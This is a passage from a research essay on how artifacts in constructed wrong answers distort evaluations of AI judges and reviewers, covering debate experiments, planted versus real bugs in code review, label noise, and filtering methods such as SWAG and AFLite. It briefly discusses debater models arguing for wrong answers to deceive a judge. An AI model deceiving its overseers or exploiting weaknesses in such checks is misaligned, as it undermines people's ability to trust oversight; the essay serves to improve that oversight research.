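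But judges may have weak hunches that they don't report. They were ranked on their final probabilities, so they had little reason to examine the options closely at the start. Forcing a choice, as Khan and colleagues did, is a better way to find out what the options reveal.

### What a floor of 60% means for the debate results

The model gives a rough idea of how much the options could have affected the other scores. When judges can't check anything, a score of 60% requires p(a − 0.5) = 0.1. For example, judges might use an artifact that is always right on 20% of the questions, or one that is right 75% of the time on 40% of them. If they used it equally often in every condition, their checking accuracy would be as follows:

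| | Reported | Artifact always right, p = 0.2 | Artifact right 75% of the time, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 78% | 72.5% | 80% |
| Debate | 88% | 85% | 97% |
| Difference | 10 points | 12.5 points | 17 points |

In both cases, the artifact makes debate's advantage over consultancy look smaller than it is. An artifact that is right only 75% of the time even lowers the scores, because the judge would have done better by relying on the arguments. Debate's true advantage could be smaller than reported only if judges used informative artifacts more often in debate than in consultancy. That seems unlikely for artifacts in the answer options, which judges could see in both conditions.

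Khan and colleagues also used the no-passage score in a better way than subtraction. They calculated how much of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it each aid closes:

share of gap recovered = (accuracy with the aid − accuracy without the story) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy without the story)

If the judge uses artifacts equally often and equally well in all three conditions, both differences contain the factor 1 − p, which cancels. In the example with a 68% baseline, if the evidence raised checking accuracy to 90%, measured accuracy would be 92%, and the formula would give (77 − 68) / (92 − 68) = 37.5%. The judge's checking accuracies give the same share, (65 − 50) / (90 − 50).

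Khan and colleagues found that debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy gap between AI judges without the story and AI judges with it. They didn't test human judges with the full story, but readers in the QuALITY study scored 89% on the hard questions. If human judges with the story also scored 89%, debate recovered 97% of the gap for people and consultancy recovered 62%. Khan and colleagues expected readers to score higher than 89% on their more carefully filtered questions. If readers scored 100%, the shares would be 70% and 45%. All these figures assume that judges use artifacts equally often, which is doubtful for judges who can read the whole story.

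The no-passage score also can't reflect artifacts in the arguments, because judges in that condition saw no arguments. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned to defend the wrong answer often conceded, which made the judge's task easy. They attribute the concessions to training that promotes honesty. A concession is an artifact of assigning a model a position it would not have chosen, and a model trying to deceive the judge would not concede.

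Concessions were rarer with the QuALITY questions, partly because a long story contains quotations that make the best distractor look true. Even so, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt produced concessions on a further 3% of questions. Khan and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same prompt, because separate instructions for the wrong side could also leave traces in what it writes.

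Timing can also give away the answer. Michael and colleagues used human debaters and noticed that the dishonest one often took longer to write, so they hid each round's speeches from the judge until both debaters had submitted theirs.

### Planted and real bugs in the same designs

A more direct way to study distortion is to give the same judges both planted and naturally occurring errors. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) did this with Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Twelve AI models each saw a specification and one piece of code and decided whether the code was correct. Most of the wrong code came from models that had tried and failed to write a correct design. Mahmud confirmed every label by running the code in a simulator.

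For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant, which is a copy of the correct code with one operator changed. This gave 504 judgements of real bugs and 504 of planted ones:

| | Real bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct code rejected | 22% | 21% |

The models missed real bugs about three times as often as mutants. The difference is statistically significant, and ten of the 12 models missed real bugs more often. An experimenter who used only the mutants would conclude that the models missed about one bug in 56, when they missed one in 18 of the real bugs.

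The gap looks smaller when measured by accuracy. Balanced accuracy is about 86% with the real bugs and 89% with the mutants. The two figures are close because the more common mistake was rejecting correct code, and the correct code was the same in both comparisons, so its rejection rate could hardly change. Researchers who report only overall accuracy could therefore overlook a large relative difference in missed bugs.

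Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to spot because one visible symbol is out of place, while a model's own mistake is in code that the model generated to look right. This could mean that the changed operator is a simpler error to understand, or that it clashes with the surrounding code in a way a reviewer can notice without working out what the code does. If models' own mistakes rarely produce such a clash, it is an artifact.

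Hiding the specification from the reviewers would help show how they find the mutants. If they still flagged mutants much more often than the correct originals, they would be reacting to something in the code itself. If they flagged both equally often, they must have found the mutants earlier by comparing the code with the specification.

### A much larger gap in code review

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (*Bigger Isn't Always Better*, 2026) found a far larger difference when they tested five models as code reviewers. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that are real) with recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer reports). The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on code with planted bugs and 0.066 on real code. Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests using only planted bugs may overstate a reviewer's ability by up to 12 times.

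But the two sets differ in almost every respect:

| | Planted bugs | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 100 | 50 |
| Source | 13 types of change, such as removing a null check, made to 8 code templates | Bug fixes from 8 open-source projects |
| Median size | 5 lines | 117 lines |
| Largest sample | 40 lines | 562 lines |
| Other content | None | Formatting changes and unrelated rewriting |
| How the researchers located the bugs | The program that planted them recorded the place | Automatically, from the lines that the fix removed or changed |

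Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor, because Haiku's F1 fell from 0.657 on changes of under 10 lines to 0.043 on changes of over 150. But all the planted bugs are in changes of 40 lines or fewer, and nearly all the real samples are larger, so comparing by size is almost the same as comparing by source. The figures also seem inconsistent, because the 92 changes of under 10 lines must nearly all contain planted bugs, yet their F1 of 0.657 is well below the 0.847 for the planted set as a whole.

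The labels for the real code are also a problem, because a line that a programmer changed while fixing a bug isn't necessarily where the bug was, especially if the programmer tidied up other code at the same time. The dataset description also doesn't make clear whether the reviewers saw the change in reverse. If they saw the fix as the programmers submitted it, they were expected to report a bug that the change removes.

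A second test suggests that the labels may account for much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues ran Haiku on another benchmark, with 50 real changes and 136 review comments that people had selected. Its F1 was 0.364, more than five times its score on the first set of real code. The projects and scoring method also differed, so better labels may not explain the whole increase. But a reviewer's score on real code evidently depends a great deal on which code the researchers use and how they label it.

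### Four explanations for a gap

Artifacts are one reason judges may do better on planted errors than on natural ones. The planted errors may also be easier to spot, the labels of natural errors may be less reliable, and researchers may have collected the natural errors in a way that made them unusually hard. Any of these four could produce the same overall gap, and all four can occur in the same dataset.

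A planted error is often a single, clear mistake, as Keramati and colleagues saw when they had a model imitate students. If natural errors are messier, planted ones are easier to catch, so c is higher on the constructed answers even when p is zero.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested an AI judge on clinical notes written by AI. The judge scored 0.939 on false statements that the researchers had planted and 0.827 on errors curated by physicians. The researchers describe the planted errors as cleaner than real failures, but the comparison doesn't show whether the judge also used traces of the editing.

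However, natural errors are not always harder to detect. In the same study, the judge also looked for facts missing from a note. It flagged real notes more often than notes with a planted omission, and it also raised more false alarms. One likely reason is that, by the judge's count, the real notes lacked about 2.0 facts each and the constructed ones 1.1. If a judge has an independent 30% chance of noticing each omission, it catches 30% of notes with one omission and 51% of notes with two.

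Labels for natural errors are noisier than labels for planted ones, because someone who plants an error usually knows that the answer is wrong, whereas labels for natural errors often come from tests or from a later fix. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud found six pairs in which the supposedly wrong code did the same thing as the correct code and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six pairs had accounted for half of the missed bugs in the original 120. Several models had appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but after Mahmud removed the faulty pairs, nine of the 12 models missed none.

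Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a tool for building websites. They originally labelled 60 of the changes wrong because each had failed a strict set of tests. When they rechecked all the labels, they found that eight of the 60 were correct and that three of the 30 labelled correct were wrong. For most of the eight, the tests had required a detail of the official fix that the bug report never mentioned, such as a function name.

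Mistakes like these lower the measured performance of a good judge. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of the changes that really are wrong and 10% of the correct ones. Of the original 60, the judge would reject about 42 of the 52 wrong ones and about one of the eight correct ones, for a measured rejection rate of 71%.

Even after the correction, the labels were still debatable. For 32 of the 55 changes that Shen and colleagues finally counted as wrong, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Dong found a similar problem among 110 short programs that failed hidden tests. Three families of AI auditors all missed the same 57, and for 44 of those the written instructions didn't settle which result the tests expected. Two AI models made that judgment after the results were in, and one of them had also run the study, so that judgment needs independent confirmation.

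Constructed answers can also be mislabeled. Dong read the auditor's complaints about reports and data that were supposed to be free of errors and found that some were justified, because the construction had introduced real defects. An experimenter who didn't read the complaints would count those detections as false alarms and underestimate the auditor's accuracy.

Researchers can use only the natural errors that somebody has found, and the way people found them affects how difficult they are. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared real bugs that programmers noticed when they first reviewed the code with real bugs that came to light only after the code was in use. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, a gap of 15 points that involves no planted errors. Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of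 40 bugs and judged 37 to be valid, so bad labels probably don't explain most of the gap.

Selection can make a set of errors easier or harder to catch. In OpenAI's study, people found the inserted bugs harder to catch than bugs in unmodified code that raters had already noticed. Shen and colleagues instead chose agents' mistakes that had passed an earlier set of tests. Their reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes in every configuration, while 11 of the 12 models in *RTLReviewBench* missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs. The tasks differ in other ways, but both sets contain honest mistakes by AI systems. Depending on which set researchers compared with planted errors, they could conclude that planting makes errors much easier to catch or hardly any easier.

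**Artifacts.** Researchers can attribute to artifacts whatever part of a gap the other three explanations don't account for, but few studies allow for all three. *RTLReviewBench* comes closest. It used the same designs and correct code for both kinds of bug, the audit had removed the bad labels, and the real bugs were chosen without regard to whether a reviewer had caught them. It is still unclear whether the mutants contain easier flaws or more noticeable traces of editing. Comparing them only with real bugs that also consist of one wrong operator would help to settle this.

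AI detectors scored lower on freely generated text than on ready-made answers. This drop is harder to interpret, because the flaws and the labels may have changed along with the way the answers were made.

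## Methods for removing artifacts, and what they leave behind

If researchers could remove every usable artifact from a set of answers, a judge's measured accuracy would equal its checking accuracy. They can remove some artifacts by producing the correct and wrong answers in the same way, or by rewriting, selecting, editing or reweighting the answers afterwards. Each method leaves other artifacts behind, and several also change which flaws the judge sees.

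### Producing both answers in the same way

A researcher can ask one writer or model for both a correct and a wrong answer, with the same instructions about length, tone and format, so that the writer's habits should appear in both. But the instructions still have to differ in asking for one answer to be wrong, and that difference can bring out a habit of its own. GPT-4's swimming pools are an example, because GPT-4 had written the true sentences too.

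Correct and wrong answers can come from identical instructions only if nobody asks for an error. Researchers can put the same question to a model many times and use an answer key to sort the attempts into correct and wrong. The wrong answers are then honest attempts too, so construction leaves no artifacts. But the researchers get no description of the flaw in each wrong answer and no control over it, and they need questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

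Even when the same model writes both the correct and the wrong answers, later steps can introduce differences between them. For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, GPT-4o wrote most of the text of both, then scored only the wrong answers for subtlety and rewrote any that scored below 4 out of 5, up to three times. If errors are easier to hide in longer answers, this step would make the wrong answers longer on average, even if the original prompts had produced equal lengths. Scoring and rewriting the correct answers in a similar way would reduce this risk.

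### Rewriting both answers with one model

When the correct and wrong answers come from different sources, researchers can have one model rewrite both in the same style. For the braking question, the model would turn the plain correct explanation and the formal wrong one into two formal explanations of about the same length.

The model may also notice that 80 metres is wrong and correct it to 40. The item then has two correct answers, and even a perfect judge can only guess between them. If rewriting repairs 5% of the wrong answers, a perfect judge scores 97.5%. Rewriting can also damage a correct answer, for example by turning "at least three people" into "three people". Researchers therefore have to recheck the labels. They can rerun the tests for a program, but a person has to reread most other kinds of answer.

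Rewriting answers to remove artifacts can invalidate some labels. In RewardBench and MT-Bench, the two answers in a pair come from different models, and *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* points out that the preference labels partly reflect their differences in style. The paper therefore treats rewriting existing answers as acceptable only where the same model wrote both and the labels are objective. It also uses that model to do the rewriting, to avoid introducing another model's style.

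Rewriting evens out tone and wording but doesn't change the content. A wrong answer that makes two more claims than the correct one will still make them afterwards, and will probably still be longer.

### Matching and stratifying on length and format

Researchers can also pick features in advance and make them equal on both sides. Zhu did this for the short answers with ten required points. A sentence of similar length replaced a missing point, but only with probability 0.65. Otherwise the place stayed empty.

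Answers with fewer correct points still had fewer sentences because of the empty places. Filling every empty place would have given all the answers ten sentences and made length almost uninformative.

If the answers can't be changed, researchers can stratify, which means dividing the items by the feature and scoring each group separately. Suppose the wrong answer is the longer one in 70 of 100 pairs. A judge who distrusts longer answers is right on 80% of those pairs and 50% of the other 30, so the measured accuracy is 71%. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers this to 65%, because length no longer favours either answer.

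Format matching can be automated. *D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025) trained a model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions to write three distractors for a given question and correct answer. A program then rejects any set in which two options are the same and has the model generate a new one. The distractors closely match the format of the correct answer, including its capitalisation and punctuation.

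Byun and Choi replaced the distractors in MMLU, a test of college subjects, and ran 21 models on both versions. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, and the models kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Neither result measures artifacts, because accuracy could have fallen if the new options gave fewer clues to the answer, were more tempting, or made some items faulty. For example, when the correct answer was "all of these", the model writing the new options sometimes wrote a false one, which made that answer wrong. The 21 models would also keep the same order if they all used artifacts about equally.

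### Adversarial filtering in SWAG

Matching deals only with features that someone has thought of. Adversarial filtering uses a classifier to search for artifacts instead. Researchers train the classifier to spot the wrong answers, discard or replace the ones it identifies, and repeat.

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method for a dataset of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. The correct ending is usually taken from the real next caption. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the filtering worked as follows:

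1. The language model writes 1,023 possible endings for each question, and the program starts with nine of them.
2. The program splits the questions at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, it looks for generated endings that the classifier finds less convincing than the real one. It replaces up to two per question with unused endings that the classifier finds more convincing.
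5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random splits until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models. The first used length and how predictable the text was to a language model, the second used which words appeared, the third used short sequences of words, and the fourth used the order of the 100 most common words, with all other words replaced by their parts of speech. Filtering reduced their combined accuracy from about 60% to near chance. Filtering against the length model alone had not been enough.

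Crowd workers then saw the real ending beside five surviving generated ones. The researchers dropped endings that the workers called gibberish. They kept the real ending as the correct answer when a worker ranked it first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. To check whether this step had brought back a difference in length, they tried always choosing the shortest ending, which scored 27.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

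Artifacts could remain even when the filter scored near chance. A different classifier, built on the pretrained language model ELMo, chose the right ending 43.6% of the time without seeing the question. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained because their filter looked only at style.

### How BERT solved SWAG

When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59.2% on complete questions and people scored 88%. BERT soon reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues investigated how in *HellaSwag* (2019). They trained BERT on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8%. When they shuffled the words within every ending, BERT's score fell less than 10 points from 86.7% if it could see the question, and to 60.4% if it couldn't. BERT seems to have learned mainly which words were typical of the language model that wrote the wrong endings.

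They then ran the filtering again with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. Nearly all the available endings had the artifact, so no selection could hide it. On endings from GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering can therefore work only if the generator produces some wrong answers without the artifact.

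After filtering, BERT's accuracy also rose with the length of the endings. The new dataset, HellaSwag, adds passages from the how-to site WikiHow, and on these BERT's accuracy settled at about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three. A longer ending gives the language model more chances to leave detectable artifacts.

Filtering also selected endings that were not clearly wrong. It lowered BERT's score on the video captions to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. Workers then rated how realistic each ending was, and the researchers replaced the generated endings that workers had found realistic and kept the questions on which workers agreed most. This raised people's score to 94%, but it also raised BERT's to 51.7% on the final test questions. The scores don't show how much of BERT's increase came from artifacts and how much from better questions.

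Over the whole dataset, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. Zellers and colleagues had filtered the dataset against BERT, yet none of the other models they tested did better.

Other datasets used simpler versions of the method. For *MCScript2.0* (2019), a reading-comprehension dataset, researchers collected three to five wrong answers per question and kept the one that was hardest for a classifier. After a single round, the classifier scored close to chance. Given what happened with SWAG, that result is weak evidence that a stronger classifier would also fail.

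### AFLite

SWAG's procedure needs hundreds of spare wrong answers for every question and has to train its classifier again in every round, which is expensive with a model as large as BERT. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which avoids both problems by discarding whole items and retraining only small classifiers:

1. Train a large language model on a small part of the dataset, and set that part aside. For *WinoGrande*, this took 6,000 of 53,000 items.
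2. Use this model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers, called its embedding.
3. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the embeddings of one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Discard the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number k, as long as they reach a threshold τ.
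6. Return to step 3, and stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size.

*MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) applied AFLite to medical NLI items with 64 classifiers, a threshold of 0.75 and a k of 500. An item that was held out 20 times and that the classifiers labelled correctly 17 times would score 0.85, so the program could discard it.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, measured the effect of filtering on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs whose hypotheses gave away their labels. They filtered with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They also trained on a random subset of the same size to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data.

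| Accuracy on SNLI | All 550,000 training items | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, complete pairs | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People, complete pairs | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The hypothesis-only score fell by 23.5 points but remained well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing, so filtering removed more than half of the advantage but not all of it. On MultiNLI, the hypothesis-only score fell from 60.3% to 44.4%. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the score of a classifier that saw only the sentence fell only slightly, from 63.9% to 59.4%.

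AFLite does seem to have removed some shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues tested models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. A model trained on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI beat one trained on all of SNLI in all three parts of HANS, by 46.3% to 28.2% in one of them. Several other tests showed little difference.

The drop in human accuracy, however, suggests that the filter removed more than artifacts. It worked from complete pairs, so it also discarded items that RoBERTa solved by understanding them, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may have removed items that were simply easy. Giving the filter only the answers would be safer for an oversight experiment, because a filter that also sees the question or the passage will discard items that a judge could legitimately check.

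### What filtering leaves behind: a small example

Suppose an experimenter has 100 correct and 100 wrong explanations of the braking question. Of the wrong ones, 70 are long and 30 short, and for the correct ones it is the other way round. A classifier that looks only at length is right on 70% of the items. The experimenter removes items that it gets right until length is balanced:

| | Long, wrong | Short, wrong | Long, correct | Short, correct |
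|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| After filtering | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The classifier is now at 50%. But suppose that, regardless of length, 60% of the wrong explanations and 20% of the correct ones end with a reassurance such as "this result is consistent with typical braking behaviour". Filtering by length doesn't change these shares. Another classifier that labels an explanation wrong if it ends this way, and correct otherwise, is right on 60% of the wrong explanations and 80% of the correct ones. Its accuracy is 70% both before and after filtering.

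Filtering can also unintentionally change the mix of flaws. Suppose that, of 100 wrong explanations, 60 contain a misconception and 40 an arithmetic slip, and that 56 of the misconceptions but only 14 of the slips are in long explanations. If the experimenter removes 40 of the long explanations at random, about 32 of those removed will contain misconceptions. The share of wrong explanations that contain a misconception then falls from 60% to about 47%.

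Mislabelled items tend to survive filtering. Suppose five of the long explanations labelled correct are really wrong. The classifier classifies them as wrong, which counts as a mistake, so the filter keeps them. Their share of the explanations labelled correct rises from 5 of 100 to 5 of 60.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found similar distortions in real data. They filtered the test items of four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. The remaining items included a disproportionate number on which human annotators had disagreed about the label. Models with the same pretrained base as the filter did especially badly, and the ranking of the models changed from one filter to another. After MultiNLI was filtered with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, though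 most had scored between 80% and 90% before. With the scores so close together, a few items could change the order.

A judge can therefore look weak just because the researchers used it, or a closely related model, as the filter. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* had this problem with its 245 hard pairs, which the researchers chose because at least one of their seven judges got them wrong. On errors of omission among these pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 70.5% to 59.2%. The researchers also built a separate set without looking at the judges' mistakes. On its 30 omission pairs, Haiku scored 33.3% and Sonnet 36.7%, a difference too small to matter with so few pairs.

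*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) uses a variant that trains two models, repeats the random split five times and takes the items with the highest average loss as its hard test items. Loss measures how far the models' predictions were from the labels, so mislabelled items tend to have a high loss, and experimenters who select items this way should recheck the labels of the ones they keep. The check that OpenAI's contractors ran against an AI critic also selects for difficulty and can keep the same kinds of bad item.

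Gururangan and colleagues doubted filtering from the start, because the hard items left over may still contain artifacts and the easy items it removes contain important kinds of inference. They suggested balancing artifacts across the labels instead.

### Adding harmless edits to correct answers

Experimenters who make wrong answers by editing can also edit the correct answers, without making them wrong, so that both carry traces of editing. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the logic with a toy dataset. A premise and a hypothesis are strings of letters, and the hypothesis follows whenever their first letters match. The researchers added the letter c to the end of every hypothesis that follows. A model trained on this data learned to rely only on the c, and did no better than guessing on data without it. If the false hypotheses also ended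 in c, the letter would not predict the label, but the first letters would still determine it.

Answers in ordinary language need the same treatment. In the heater solution, the harmful edit replaces 4.2 with 2.1 in step 3. A harmless edit could reword the step as "Each kilogram of water needs 4.2 kilojoules per degree".

Suppose a judge can't check the physics but notices signs of editing in 60% of the edited answers and rejects those. If only the wrong answers are edited, this judge rejects 60% of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. If half of the correct answers get harmless edits, balanced accuracy falls to 65%, and if all of them do, it falls to 50%.

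Harmless edits can't balance the contradictions that a harmful edit creates, because they don't create any. So the experimenter still has to carry the harmful change through the later steps. Some edits intended as harmless will introduce real errors. This is easy to check in programs, because the harmless version should pass the tests that the buggy version fails.

### Balancing or reversing a cue

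Instead of changing the answers, researchers can give some of them more weight. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this with SNLI. They trained BERT to estimate the probability of each item's label from the hypothesis alone, always using a model that had not trained on that item. Each item then got the weight

w = 1 / ((1 − ε) × P(label | hypothesis) + ε)

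When ε is zero, the weight is 1 divided by the probability. Suppose there are only two labels and 90 of 100 sentences with "nobody" are false. Each false sentence gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each true one a weight of 10, so the two groups each have a total weight of 100 and the word no longer predicts the label.

The small constant ε keeps the weights from exploding. If BERT estimates the probability of an item's label as 0.001, the item's weight is 1,000 without ε and about 91 with ε at 0.01. The constant also matters for how well the cue is balanced. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the weighted hypotheses and measured how well it could predict the ordinary SNLI test labels:

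| Training data | AUROC, hypothesis only |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.85 |
| Weighted, ε = 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Weighted, ε = 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Weighted, ε = 0 | 0.48 |

Without ε, the score fell below 0.5, so the classifier had learned the cues slightly the wrong way round. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated probabilities. The same could happen to an experienced judge if researchers filter or reweight too strongly. The judge would then suspect the correct answers, and measured accuracy would be lower than checking accuracy.

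These figures show what a classifier learned from the weighted data, and the test items did not change. In an oversight experiment, researchers would apply the weights to the judge's verdicts, which would leave them with less information. The effective number of items is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 100 sentences with "nobody", that is 200² / 1,111, or 36.

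Using each answer twice, once labeled correct and once labeled wrong, exactly balances every cue in the answers, as in Niven and Kao's test of argument comprehension. The heater solution that gives 42 minutes is correct for a 3-kilowatt heater and wrong for a 6-kilowatt one. But if the experiment includes both questions, every wrong answer has the same kind of error, a mismatch with its question. A judge could notice that the solution uses 3 kilowatts where the question gives 6, without knowing anything about heat. The same judge also should not see both copies, since they could work out that one must be wrong.

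### What researchers should publish

Since each method can leave something behind, readers need to see what remained after the last step, including any manual checks of the items. Four kinds of figures would allow them to judge for themselves:

- The distribution of length for correct and wrong answers, in words and in sentences. Averages are not enough, because two sets can have the same average and still differ at the extremes. Zhu's answers show why sentences matter as well as words. The AUROC of length gives a useful summary.
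- An answer-only baseline, before and after the removal method, with the score expected from guessing and the number of test items. The classifier should be at least as capable as the judges and should have played no part in the filtering. On SWAG, the filter's own score was near chance while a newer model reached 74.8%. A baseline from the judges themselves, with the question and evidence hidden, would show what they can get from the answers.
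- A blind discrimination test against naturally occurring wrong answers with similar flaws, reported with the hit rate, the false alarm rate and a confidence interval. If the researchers claim that testers can't tell the sets apart, they should also give the margin they chose for an equivalence test.
- The judge's accuracy by stratum. Strata should include items on which the strongest remaining cue points to the right verdict and those on which it points to the wrong one, as well as each type of flaw and each model that wrote the wrong answers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, judges scored up to 40 points lower on some kinds of error when Claude had written the wrong answers instead of GPT-4o.

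Researchers who filter should also report how many items they discarded at each step and which model did the filtering. If they keep the discarded items, others can run the judge on them too. A judge that does much better on the discarded items than on the rest may be using artifacts, but those items may also be easier to check, so researchers should interpret this gap as carefully as any other gap between two sets of answers.
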